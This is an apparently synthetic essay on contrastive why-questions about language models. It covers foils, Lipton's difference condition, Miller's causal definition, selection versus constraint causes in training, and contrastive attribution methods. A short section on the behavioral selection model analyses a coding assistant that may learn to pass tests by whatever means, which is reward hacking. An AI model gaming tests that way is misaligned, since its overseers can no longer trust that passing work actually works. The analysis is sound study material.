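# Contrastive explanation of differences in model behaviour across checkpoints, training data and inputs

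## What a contrastive why-question about a model asks

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?". Philosophers developed the idea from about 1980 onwards, and researchers who study machine-learning models have since borrowed it. What happened is called the fact, and the alternative the questioner has in mind is called the foil. Questioners often leave the foil unstated, so the listener has to guess it.

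Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, gives two reasons why foils matter. People tend to ask "why?" when they expected something else, so the foil shows the gap in their understanding. An answer that addresses the foil is also shorter, because it can skip every cause that the fact and the foil share. Suppose a program that labels pictures of animals labels one "crow". If someone asks why, the beak, feathers and wings are a fair answer. They don't explain why it chose "crow" rather than "magpie", since a magpie has them too. A good answer to that question would mention the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan.

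### One output, several questions

A language model is a program that continues a text. It reads the text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, which the program uses to pick the next token. The logits depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts gradually. Large models have billions of them. Developers save copies of the weights during training and before and after later updates. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint and can be run as a separate model.

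Suppose such a model receives the words "The keys to the cabinet" and continues with "are". This is correct English, because the verb agrees with "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" comes right before it. The question of why the model continued with "are" has at least four readings. For simplicity, the foil is the token "is" in all of them.

| Why "are" rather than ... | Did the foil happen? | What differs between the two sides |
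|---|---|---|
| "is", from the same model after the same words? | No | Only the outcome |
| what the model produces after "The key to the cabinets"? | Yes | The input |
| what an earlier checkpoint produced after the same words? | Yes | The weights |
| what a model trained on other data produces after the same words? | Only if someone trained that model | The training data, and through them the weights |

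These readings call for different answers. "Because 'keys' is plural" is a decent answer when the foil is "is", and also when the foil is the output after the other phrase. It doesn't explain a difference between two checkpoints, because both received the same plural noun. That difference lies in the weights, or further back, in what happened during training between the two saves. When the question is about other training data, answering it may require training a second large model, which is expensive. If nobody has done so, the foil is a guess about what that model would have produced.

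Bas van Fraassen named the set of alternatives the "contrast class" in 1980. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) discusses his example, the question of why Adam ate the apple. It may mean why he ate the apple rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why Adam, rather than Satan, ate it. "He was hungry" may explain why he didn't throw the apple away, but it doesn't explain why he didn't eat another fruit instead. On van Fraassen's account, as Miller reports it, the questioner assumes that the fact is true and that every other member of the contrast class is false. The answer must then be true and relevant to that fact in that class.

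A contrastive why-question is easier to answer when its contrast class is narrow. Gijsbers gives the example of a man who hates plays but went to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*. He can explain this choice by his preference for contemporary drama without explaining why he went to a play at all, because the person asking has already granted that he went to one or the other. Similarly, anyone who asks why a model produced "are" rather than "is" has granted that it would produce one of these two verbs, so the answer need not explain why the model did not continue with "on the wall".

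A numerical counterpart to this concession is the logit difference, which is the logit of the fact token minus the logit of the foil token. If the model gives "are" a logit of 9 and "is" a logit of 6, the difference is 3. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so "are" is e³, or about 20, times as likely as "is". Anything that raises both logits by the same amount, such as the fact that a verb comes next, cancels in the subtraction.

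### The difference condition

Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* defends a rule, now known as the difference condition, for choosing which causes to cite in answer to a contrastive why-question. The answer should cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Suppose Smith contracted paresis, a late consequence of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. If only Smith had syphilis, it explains why he rather than Jones fell ill. If Jones had it too, it doesn't explain the contrast, although it is still a cause of Smith's illness. Lipton compares this to a controlled experiment, except that the experimenter looks for a difference to discover a cause, and the explainer uses the difference to choose which cause to cite.

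David Lewis had proposed another test, which is to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Lipton objects that too much passes this test when the fact and the foil are separate events. Smith's syphilis could never have caused paresis in Jones, so it passes even if Jones also had syphilis. The same problem arises with the two cabinet phrases. The first word of "The keys to the cabinet" presumably helps produce "are", and that occurrence could not have caused anything in a separate run on another phrase. It therefore explains the difference by Lewis's test, but not by Lipton's, because the other phrase also begins with "The".

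Lipton acknowledges that his rule works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare. When the mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls, the rising temperature made the difference, but there is no second thermometer from which a corresponding rise is missing. Asking why a model produced "are" rather than "is" raises the same problem, because there is only one model, one input and one run. Lipton also leaves open how to tell which event in the foil's history "corresponds" to the cause, and what to say when there are several differences, perhaps with opposing effects. This last question is serious for anyone comparing two checkpoints, which usually differ in many ways.

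Some philosophers doubt that contrastive questions are a separate kind. Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" means "why P and not Q?". Miller, following a point of Lipton's, gives an insect classifier as a counterexample. Someone who knows only that the insect in the picture has four wings can say why the program called it a bee rather than a fly, but cannot give the full cause of either outcome. Gijsbers thinks that the two camps conflated different questions. He argues that the case of Smith and Jones contains two explanations, one for each man, that apply the same generalisation, and he calls this a contrast of parallels. The contrast between "are" and "is" in a single run needs only one explanation. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, regards the whole dispute as merely linguistic. Even if Shan is right, Gijsbers's distinction is useful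 in practice because it separates questions that require examining one run from questions that require examining two.

Researchers use attributions and interventions to find the causes. An attribution is a score for how much an input token, an internal component, a weight or a training example contributed to an output. An intervention sets one thing to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the mechanism alone, so that researchers can observe what follows. Replacing "keys" with "key" is an intervention on the input, and overwriting a number inside the network in the middle of a run is an intervention on its internal state. An attribution need not be contrastive. If a researcher scores the tokens by their contribution to the logit of "are" alone, "to" and "the" may receive positive scores just for making a verb likely. Scoring the tokens by their contribution to the difference between the logits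 of "are" and "is" leaves out whatever helped both verbs equally.

### Miller's definition of a contrastive cause

Miller turns Lipton's rule into a formal definition using structural causal models, in the form that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave them. Such a model consists of variables and functions. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, and one full assignment of values to them is a context. Every other variable is endogenous and has a function that computes its value from the values of other variables, without loops, so the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables. Where the foil never happened, Miller constructs the missing second case by an intervention. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged, as McAreavey and Liu (2023) state in *Modifications of the Miller definition of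 contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*.

A drastically simplified causal model of the cabinet case has the input text as its context and four endogenous variables:

- H, the number of the head noun, the one with which the verb has to agree ("keys": plural)
- L, the number of the last noun before the verb ("cabinet": singular)
- V, whether a verb is due (yes)
- O, the output

When a verb is due, the function for O gives "are" if H is plural and "is" if H is singular. Otherwise, it gives some other token. It ignores L. No real network is this simple, but this toy example is enough to try out the definition.

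Miller starts from Halpern's later definition of an actual cause. A set of variable values is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions. First, the values and the event both occur. Second, the event would not have occurred under some other values of those variables, possibly with further variables held at their actual values. Third, no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions. In the toy, "H is plural" and "a verb is due" are each an actual cause of "are". The number of the last noun is not a cause, since changing it does not change the output. A partial cause is all or part of an actual cause.

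Miller then distinguishes two forms of question, whose names differ between versions of the paper. In the published version, a counterfactual question asks why P happened rather than Q, where Q did not occur. A bi-factual question asks why P happened in one situation but Q in another. Miller calls Q a "foil" in the first form and a "surrogate" in the second. Lipton uses "foil" for both, which is harmless as long as one keeps track of whether the foil happened.

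A contrastive cause for a counterfactual question is a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, where x are the actual values of the variables X and y are other values. Miller sets five conditions, numbered CC1 to CC5.

- **CC1.** X = x is a partial cause of the fact. "H is plural" qualifies, and so does "a verb is due".
- **CC2.** The foil did not occur. The model did not produce "is".
- **CC3.** Under some intervention, X = y is a partial cause of the foil. Set H to singular, and the function for O gives "is".
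- **CC4.** No variable in X has the same value on both sides. This is Lipton's difference condition, and it removes "a verb is due", which "is" would have needed just as much as "are".
- **CC5.** X is as large as the other conditions allow, so that the answer drops nothing relevant.

The remaining pair is ⟨H = plural, H = singular⟩. This means that the model produced "are" rather than "is" because the head noun was plural, and "is" would have required a singular head noun.

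CC3 implies that the foil must be an outcome the causal model can reach. The toy has no rule that yields "were", so no pair can explain why it produced "are" rather than "were". Miller holds that the proper reply to such a question is to explain why the foil was infeasible. That reply cites a constraint, which is a different kind of cause from one that favoured "are" over another outcome the toy could have produced. Miller also proves that imposing the foil-side values of all mutually consistent contrastive causes brings about the foil. Experimenters can therefore use a proposed contrastive cause to predict what a particular intervention will do.

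Bi-factual questions about a single model are simpler because the second case has actually occurred. The conditions (BC1 to BC4) require a partial cause of the fact in one context and a partial cause of the foil in the other, with no value in common, and again the largest such set. For "The keys to the cabinet" against "The key to the cabinets", the answer is again ⟨H = plural, H = singular⟩. Both nouns differ between the two phrases, but the definition discards the change in L because the toy's function, which is known in advance, ignores it. Someone who saw only the two outputs could not rule out a function that always chose the verb opposite in number to the last noun. Changing "keys" to "key" and leaving "cabinet" alone would distinguish the two functions, which is why researchers prefer pairs of inputs that differ in only one controlled respect.

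Miller adds a second layer, which defines when a contrastive cause counts as an explanation for a particular person. He represents what that person knows by the set of contexts they consider possible, and requires that they learn something they were unsure of from the cited pair. This layer builds on Halpern and Pearl's original definition of explanation, which Halpern has since revised. For example, if either lightning or a dropped match alone would have started a forest fire, and the questioner has ruled nothing out beforehand, the original definition yields no explanation of the fire. Under the revised definition, the lightning is an explanation and so is the match. McAreavey and Liu show that Miller's definition inherits such defects and propose two repaired variants. The pairs worked out above do not depend on this layer.

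### When the model itself has changed

The bi-factual form also covers two different models, which is the case that matters most for comparing checkpoints. Miller describes developers feeding new data into a learning algorithm to produce an updated model, and someone then asking why the answer has changed, possibly for the same input.

The values of variables are then no longer enough, because the functions may differ too. Miller therefore pairs each cause with the smallest set of functions needed to derive the outcome, and calls the result a restricted cause. His general conditions, BC1G to BC4G, correspond to the simple ones. One model must contain a partial restricted cause of the fact, and the other a partial restricted cause of the foil. The two causes may not share a function or a value. The pair must again be as large as possible, and both causes must include the same variables wherever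 they can. Miller interprets this to mean that they may include different variables only if one model lacks a variable that the other has.

Suppose that the earlier checkpoint, the reference model in this comparison, made the verb agree with the last noun and so continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". The later checkpoint makes the verb agree with the head noun. Both received the same text, so H is plural and L is singular for both. Because no value differs, the answer contains only the functions, "agree with the head noun" for the later checkpoint and "agree with the last noun" for the earlier one. The reply "because 'keys' is plural" is correct for two of the other readings but fails a formal condition here.

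In Miller's example, an insect classifier returns "Unknown" for a picture of a bee with only five legs. An extended version that can also use a label someone has attached to the picture returns "Bee". The contrastive cause is the changed output function together with the label, a variable with no counterpart in the old model.

The fact and the foil may be the same event. Miller gives an example in which a variable once took the maximum of two others and later copied one of them, while the final output stayed at 0. The question is then why the outcome stayed the same after the update, and the answer is still a pair of functions, one from before the update and one from after. Similarly, the two cabinet checkpoints both produce "are" after "The keys to the cabinets", where both nouns are plural, but for different reasons. Comparing only their outputs on such phrases would not reveal any change.

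Gijsbers's contrast of parallels does not apply here, at least not at the level of the rule for choosing the verb, because it requires the same generalisation to explain both cases, and the generalisation is what changed between these checkpoints. Miller's definition does apply, but it presupposes an explainer who has the complete causal model and knows which variables it contains. The toy meets this condition trivially. In a real network, an update typically shifts very many weights by small amounts. If the variables are the individual units of the network, almost every function differs between the two checkpoints. Since the definition requires the largest admissible pair, the answer may then run to millions of entries, all of them correct but none of much use to a reader. If the variables are "number of the head noun" and "number of the last noun", the answer fits on one line, but somebody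 has to show that the network really computes with these quantities.

The definition also doesn't cover why the functions changed. Lipton's "history of the foil" can extend back into training, whereas Miller identifies the history with the causal model and its context. A larger causal model can remove this limit by including the training process, with the training data, the number of training steps and the random starting weights as exogenous variables. The same functions then produce both checkpoints, so the simple conditions apply again and the answer cites a difference in values, namely that the model had been trained on certain examples by the later checkpoint but not by the earlier one. The same approach works for the question about a model trained on other data, with the data set as the variable that differs. So a researcher who cites a change in the weights and a researcher who cites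 a batch of training examples can both satisfy Miller's conditions, each for a different causal model. Choosing between their answers requires knowing what the questioner wants to do about the difference.

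## Selection, constraint and hybrid causes

In the toy model of the cabinet phrases, "why 'are' rather than 'were'?" needed a different kind of answer from "why 'are' rather than 'is'?", because "were" was impossible. Philosophers of science have debated a simpler case, the honeycomb, and Christopher Pincock uses it to argue that contrasts come in types.

### Why honeycomb cells are hexagons

Bees pack cells of about the same size side by side, without gaps. According to the science magazine Nautilus, only three regular shapes (with all sides and angles equal) can fill a flat surface this way: triangles, squares and hexagons. Bees use energy to make wax, and hexagons need the least wall of the three. The table gives the perimeter of a single cell with an area of 1. Neighbouring cells share walls, so each cell accounts for only half of its perimeter, but this doesn't change the order of the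 three shapes.

| Regular shape | Perimeter | Angle at each corner | Fills the surface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 4.56 | 60° | Yes |
| Square | 4.00 | 90° | Yes |
| Pentagon | 3.81 | 108° | No |
| Hexagon | 3.72 | 120° | Yes |
| Octagon | 3.64 | 135° | No |

Honeycomb cells are hexagonal rather than square because a hexagon takes about 7% less wall to enclose the same area, though squares would also have fitted together. They are hexagonal rather than regular pentagons because pentagons leave gaps. The corners that meet at a point have to add up to 360°, and three pentagon corners make 324° while four make 432°. The amount of wax needed doesn't explain why the cells aren't pentagons, since a single pentagon takes less wall than a square of the same area.

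Explaining why the cells are hexagons rather than another regular shape takes both the perimeter and the need to fill the surface. An octagon has a shorter perimeter than a hexagon of the same area, so perimeter alone would favour the octagon. The need to fill the surface rules out the octagon but leaves triangles and squares, which have longer perimeters than the hexagon for the same area.

A selection cause makes a process favour the fact over a foil that it could also have reached. For example, honeycomb cells are hexagonal rather than square because hexagons use less wax. A constraint cause puts the foil out of reach, whatever the process favours. The cells could not have been regular pentagons, because the angles of regular pentagons don't let them fit together without gaps. If an answer needs both kinds of cause, it gives a hybrid cause. Explanations can also be sorted in other ways.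 *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* sorts them by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation.

A small change in the foil can change the kind of cause. Some irregular pentagons do fill a surface. One is shaped like a house, a square with a right-angled gable on top, and it fits together if every other row is upside down. With an area of 1, its perimeter is about 3.95. So the answer to "why hexagons rather than house-shaped pentagons?" is again that hexagons need less wax.

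Nobody disputes the geometry, but it doesn't explain how the cells came to be hexagonal. Nautilus reports that Darwin thought natural selection had given bees an instinct for building cells that save energy and time. On a rival account, bees make round cells and the soft wax then flows until the walls between them are flat, as happens when soap bubbles press together. If that is right, the wax could not have formed squares, and a physical constraint explains even why the cells are hexagonal rather than square.

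*The silent hexagon* (2017) tries to resolve a dispute between Pincock and Alan Baker about explaining the honeycomb's shape by its optimality. It argues that explanations of how bees build the comb are more promising, mainly because an optimal shape doesn't reveal which optimisation led to it. Similarly, even if a trained network's behaviour achieves the lowest possible loss, that may not be why the network has it.

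### What selects and what constrains in training

Training needs a number to improve. Developers use either a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, or a reward, which measures how good they are. The standard method, gradient descent, changes all the weights w a little at each step:

w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign makes training move in the opposite direction, in which L falls fastest. In this formula L determines what the process favours, but where the process can go depends largely on the starting weights, the number of steps, and the architecture (the layout of the network, which fixes how the weights affect the outputs).

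*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) describes the architecture as defining the space of possible solutions, within which optimisation must find good parameters. A convolutional layer detects the same features at every location in an image, so it cannot learn a feature for the top left corner alone. Some of these limits are mathematical. A network with no layer between its inputs and its output cannot compute "one or the other, but not both", whatever the training data. This is like the case of the pentagons, except that a developer can remove the limit by adding a layer.

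The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can also make a foil impossible. Suppose it turns every letter into lower case. The model then writes "london" rather than "London" because its vocabulary contains no capitals, and rewarding capitals during training could not change this. Starting weights can make a foil impossible too. If two units in a layer start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, ordinary gradient descent gives both the same updates, so they remain identical. Developers avoid this by starting from random weights.

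Whether gradient descent is "selection" in a biologist's sense is debatable. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts it as cumulative selection on the network's parameters, but raises the objection that the variation is not completely random, because the gradient biases it. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) places the random variation at the start of training. On its account, training begins with a large stock of random weight patterns, strengthens those that reduce error and weakens the rest, but cannot add new variation later without disrupting what the network has learned. The definition of a selection cause doesn't depend on which view is right, since it requires only that the process favour one reachable outcome over another. But if training cannot replenish its variation, the starting weights limit which outcomes it can reach.

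Developers also select in the everyday sense, for example when they save twenty checkpoints and release the one with the best test score. *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (Witteveen, 2019) illustrates what such a choice cannot explain with the example of Rose, who always has blue-eyed partners because she prefers them to brown-eyed ones. Her preference explains why all her partners have blue eyes, but not why Thom, her current partner, has them, since his eyes were blue before she met him. Witteveen argues that natural selection can likewise explain why a trait spread through a population, but that only inheritance and development can explain why a given individual has it.

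By the same reasoning, if the released checkpoint refuses to give medical advice, the developers' choice doesn't explain why that checkpoint refuses, because it already did so before they picked it. But gradient descent changes the network itself, so the loss can help explain why a particular network behaves as it does. In this respect, gradient descent is closer to development than to Rose's choice of partners.

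### A test with four training runs

Regular pentagons cannot tile a surface, so experiments cannot test part of the honeycomb case. Developers, by contrast, can usually change what training favours and what it can produce, separately or together.

Suppose users write to an assistant in Welsh, and we want to explain why it answers in English rather than Welsh. The developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, raters score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training can reinforce Welsh answers only if the model writes some. To get more Welsh answers, the developers can raise the reward for Welsh, start from a checkpoint that already writes Welsh often, or do both. The table gives invented percentages of Welsh answers after training for four such assistants.

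| Change | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C | Assistant D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher reward for Welsh | 93 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Different starting checkpoint | 2 | 95 | 4 | 88 |
| Both | 96 | 97 | 94 | 98 |
| Kind of cause | Selection | Constraint | Hybrid | Hybrid |

Assistant A could write Welsh all along, but its raters preferred English. B's raters would have preferred Welsh, but they never saw any. C's raters preferred English, and its starting checkpoint never wrote Welsh. D's raters didn't care which language it used, and its starting checkpoint wrote Welsh in only one in 10,000 answers.

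C and D both need a hybrid answer, but developers would have to treat them differently. Either of C's two obstacles was enough on its own to keep it from answering in Welsh, so a team that removes only one will see almost no improvement and may wrongly conclude that the obstacle it removed didn't matter. D's outcome required both that Welsh was rare at the start and that nothing in the reward made up for it, so removing either cause is enough to change the outcome.

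Biology has a hybrid explanation like D's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in its entry on adaptationism, the view that natural selection is central to explaining traits. Symons proposed that the female orgasm exists because strong selection for the male orgasm combined with a developmental constraint. The tissue responsible forms in both sexes, long before they differ. On this account, females would lack the trait if either the selection on males or the shared tissue were absent.

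Developers should repeat the run with neither change, using different random seeds, to find out how much the percentage varies by itself. If those runs ranged from 0 to 90 percent, the other rows would mean very little. The two changes also have to be separate, which is hard to achieve. A checkpoint that writes good Welsh has probably seen a lot of Welsh text, which may have changed more than its command of the language. Four training runs, each repeated several times, are also expensive for a large model.

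Some philosophers would object to calling a constraint a cause. *Explanation in Biology*, a survey, classes constraint-based explanations as non-causal. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, says the same of explanations that rest on facts stronger than ordinary causal laws. One such fact seems to be that pentagons leave gaps.

The encyclopedia entry connects the disagreement to rival theories of causation. If a cause has to be part of a process or transfer energy, a constraint is only the background against which selection works. If a cause is something that would change the outcome if it were changed, a constraint can qualify, because it prevents some outcomes. The Welsh test relies on this interventionist notion. Sansom proposed a similar comparison for biology, between lineages with a constraint and lineages without it. If their outcomes differ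 and all else is equal, the constraint made a difference.

### When a task leaves few solutions

An explanation by constraints can be informative even when nobody can follow what happens inside the network. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue this about neural networks as models of the brain. They consider a system intelligible to people who understand how its behaviour depends on the factors responsible for it.

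One way to predict the effect of a change to a system without running anything is to use a short formula that describes the system. For example, neurons in V1, an early visual area of the brain, respond to edges, and a simple equation describes roughly which edges they respond to. A scientist can see from the equation what would happen if neurons for some orientation were missing. Deep networks may not have such a formula. The other way is to ask what the system has to achieve and which designs that requirement rules out.

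Cao and Yamins begin with a single-layer network by Olshausen and Field, which was optimised for two competing goals: transmitting the input accurately and keeping total activation low. It developed edge patterns much like those in V1, although nobody had built them in. Their main evidence is deeper convolutional networks that researchers trained to recognise objects without using brain recordings. The inner layers of these networks predicted the responses of neurons in several visual areas as well as or better than models fitted directly to such recordings. Cao and Yamins argue that this would be a wild coincidence if the task and the architecture were completely the wrong constraints.

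Cao and Yamins interpret this result by picturing every possible setting of a network's parameters as a point in a landscape, where height represents performance on the task. If there is a single peak, with all the good solutions close to it, any system that does the task well must have certain features, and it is informative to learn that the outcome was not an accident. If there are many peaks far apart, the outcome is mostly an accident of history. They think the visual networks are closer to the single-peak case.

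They count the task as a constraint, alongside the architecture. In the terms used for the honeycomb, the task selects and the architecture constrains. The distinction hardly matters when there is a single peak, because every alternative either performs worse or is impossible for that type of network, but it matters in other cases. The match between networks and brains is evidence that the task and the architecture together narrow the options, but not of how much each contributes. To measure each contribution, researchers would have to train the same architecture on another task and another architecture on the same task. These runs correspond to the two middle rows of the Welsh table.

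A mathematical proof that training leads to a certain structure would be stronger evidence than any number of matches. *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* describes a hypothetical theorem that a broad class of networks learns "natural abstractions", roughly the concepts that the data suggest. Given such a theorem, a researcher who found a circuit (a group of connected units with a definite function) for one of these concepts could work out where to look for its counterpart in another network trained on similar data, perhaps with a different architecture. It would then be reasonable to explain the circuit in both networks by saying that the data and the task require it.

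### When several motives earn the same reward

If several possible results of training perform equally well, performance cannot explain why training produced one rather than another. The behavioral selection model, an account from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies this to a trained system's motives, meaning whatever inside the system steers its behaviour towards some result. Raters and automatic tests score only the behaviour, and several motives can produce the same behaviour.

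Suppose a coding assistant earns a reward of 1 if its program passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. Training might produce a version that aims at working programs, or one that aims at passing tests by whatever means. Both versions pass 90% of the time, so their average reward is 0.9. A third version, which aims at the shortest possible program, averages 0.4. The reward then explains why the assistant doesn't aim at short programs, but not why it aims at working programs rather than at passing tests. Those two versions have the same average reward, and Lipton's difference condition excludes whatever they share.

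When several motives would produce the same rewarded behaviour, the reward can't explain why a model acquired one rather than another. The starting checkpoint may already have leaned towards one of the motives, the order of the training examples may have given one a head start, or one may be simpler for the network to represent (some researchers model training as a trade-off between loss and simplicity). Each of these is a fact about the route that training took or the options open to it. People who say that a model "was rewarded for" a certain motive often overlook the possibility that several other motives would have produced the rewarded behaviour just as well.

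Such a tie depends on the training inputs. Suppose one task in fifty has a faulty test, which rejects every correct program and accepts a wrong one. If the version that aims at passing tests still averages 0.9, while the other version fails all the faulty tests, the other version's average drops to about 0.88. The gap is small, but one motive now leads to more reward than the other, and a long training run may amplify the difference. So developers who suspect a tie should think of inputs on which the two motives would lead to different behaviour, and check whether the training data contained any.

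### Disfavoured or out of reach?

One weakness of the scheme is that reach comes in degrees. From a given starting point, gradient descent may arrive at some solutions easily, at others rarely, and at some never. Biologists have the same difficulty with developmental constraints. The encyclopedia entry quotes a 1985 definition by Maynard Smith and colleagues, which defines a developmental constraint as either a bias in the variants that an organism's development produces or a limit on them. A bias makes some outcomes more probable than others, as one expects of a cause, but according to the entry it is harder to say whether a limit causes anything.

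Strict limits are rare in language models. The formula that turns logits into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in principle a model can write anything its tokens can spell. Assistant D's starting checkpoint wrote Welsh with a probability p of 1 in 10,000. If p stays the same while training samples N answers, the probability of at least one Welsh answer is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is about 10% for 1,000 answers, 63% for 10,000 and over 99.99% for 100,000.

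With only 1,000 answers, a higher reward for Welsh would therefore usually achieve nothing, because the raters would have no Welsh answers to reward. D's results would look like B's, and the developers would report a constraint cause. With 100,000 answers they would report a hybrid cause, even though only the training budget had changed.

Evolutionary theory has a version of this problem. Eshel and Feldman distinguished short-term evolution, which acts on a fixed set of genotypes, from long-term evolution, in which mutations keep adding new ones. A population that cannot reach an optimum in the short term may still reach it in the long term if the right mutations appear in time and the environment stays stable. Reinforcement learning has some of this long-term potential because the model keeps producing varied answers. But if *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of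 AI* is right that networks cannot replenish their stock of weight patterns, a longer training run may not be enough to reach the optimum.

Selection can also create the barrier. Amundson separated constraints on form, where an organism's development cannot produce a variant, from constraints on adaptation, where a lineage would have to get worse before it could get better. In training, the counterpart of a constraint on adaptation is a better solution behind a ridge of higher loss that small downhill steps do not cross. A different loss function might have no such ridge, and a different starting point might avoid it, so the test would give the same pattern as for Assistant D. *Why don't zebras have machine guns* goes further and argues that treating selection and constraint as distinct causes is problematic, because the effects that biologists attribute to constraints have a simpler explanation.

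That seems too strong for trained models, since developers can replace the reward and keep the starting checkpoint, or the other way round. But it is a good reason to state a budget with every claim of a constraint. Another team can test "out of reach within 100,000 sampled answers from this checkpoint", but can hardly test "out of reach" on its own unless the limit is absolute, like the missing capitals.

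The budget matters especially when comparing two checkpoints from a single run. They share the loss, the architecture, the tokenizer and the starting weights, so by the difference condition none of these explains on its own why the later one behaves differently. They differ in the later checkpoint's additional steps and the data used in them. If the run was already heading towards the new behaviour, the explanation may be that the earlier checkpoint had not reached it yet, which is a constraint cause specific to that point in training. If the developers changed the reward between the two checkpoints, a selection cause is also possible.

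The range of foils matters as much as the budget. *Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins 2006) has a section on "zoom and grain" in the biological debate, and the encyclopedia entry reports a later version of the proposal. In a close-up view, with only a few peaks in the landscape, most populations may be on or near a peak, and selection explains a lot. Over a much wider range of possible forms, most of the space is empty, often because of constraints. Selection probably explains why zebras don't have slightly longer legs, but not why they don't have machine guns. Similarly, the reward probably explains why a chatbot gave a short refusal rather than a slightly longer one. It gave a refusal rather than a watercolour because the program can only produce text.

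## Explaining one model by contrasting outputs and near-identical inputs

Explaining a behaviour by rewards or starting weights requires information about training that a model's users rarely have. Many researchers instead try to explain why a model produced one output rather than another using only the finished model. They compare two outputs the model could give to the same text, or its behaviour on two nearly identical texts.

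### Attributing a difference

An additive attribution method divides a token's logit among the input words. Suppose such a method gives the following contributions for "The keys to the cabinet" (the numbers are invented).

| Input | Contribution to "are" | Contribution to "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| "keys" | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| "cabinet" | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
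| The rest | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total | 7.2 | 5.9 | 1.3 |

"The" has the highest score for "are" but drops out of the comparison, because it helps "is" just as much. If cᵢ stands for the contribution of input token i, then

logit(fact) − logit(foil) = Σᵢ [cᵢ(fact) − cᵢ(foil)]

This applies Lipton's difference condition in graded form. "Keys" contributes 1.5, more than the total difference of 1.3, because "cabinet" contributes slightly in favour of "is". Removing "keys" would not necessarily leave "is" ahead by 0.2, because removing one word can change how the model uses the others.

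*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced contrastive explanation for language models. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) had already done something similar for text classifiers, which choose among a few labels. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and each choice depends on grammar, tense and meaning at once, so an explanation of a single token mixes the evidence for all of these. For example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit. The word that favours "barking" over the foil, or alternative output, is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

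Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods. The easiest to follow is erasure, which blanks out input token i and compares the effects on the two candidates:

score of i = [q(fact) − q(fact without i)] − [q(foil) − q(foil without i)]

Here q is the model's output for a candidate. Erasure needs a new model run for every token. The other two methods use the gradient of the difference, which is how fast the difference changes when the numbers representing a token change slightly. Multiplying this gradient by those numbers gives a signed score. Taking only the gradient's size is simpler, but doesn't show which candidate the token favoured.

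Yin and Neubig tested the three methods on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, where one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. They chose 12 grammatical patterns and wrote rules to find the word that determines the correct choice, such as the subject in subject-verb agreement. They checked how highly each method ranked that word for GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). Overall, the contrastive versions ranked it higher than the ordinary versions, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be greater when the word was further from the prediction. In a separate study, contrastive explanations helped people predict which of two words the model would choose.

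The BLiMP test scores an explanation on whether it names the word that matters in English grammar. But a model may get the verb right by some shortcut, and an accurate explanation of the shortcut would then score badly.

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, avoided this problem by checking scores against interventions. They studied attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token's position to another's. In their main task, a model needs an earlier sentence to translate a pronoun correctly. They forced individual heads to attend to the relevant words and recorded which changes improved the translations. Then they tested whether gradients could identify those changes in advance, using a measure on which 1 is perfect. For the model EuroLLM 1.7B, gradients based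 only on the probability of the right word scored 0.005, while gradients based on a comparison between the right and wrong translations scored 0.39 to 0.54, depending on the formula. Contrasting helped in every test, but the gap was much smaller for auxiliary verbs with another model, at 0.36 against 0.45 to 0.52.

The contrast can also be between activations inside the network. For text classifiers, *Contrast-CAT* (2025) subtracts activations that belong to other classes. It reports that this gave the best attributions and that subtracting activations from the same class gave the worst.

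### Failures on ordinary benchmarks

Most mistakes lack the obvious foil that grammar exercises and pronouns provide. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried contrastive attribution on failures from four widely used benchmarks. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions, GAIA2 tests whether they can complete long tasks with software tools, MATH tests mathematics, and EvalPlus tests programming. The failures came from Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights, which are small by current standards. The inputs averaged 54 tokens on IFEval and more than 12,000 on GAIA2.

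The researchers needed a fact and a foil for each failure. They used the target token, the first token at which the answer goes wrong, as the fact. Four other language models each proposed a target token, and human annotators checked the cases in which at least two models agreed. On IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, at least two models chose exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases. This rises to 87% to 89% if proposals up to three tokens apart count as agreement.

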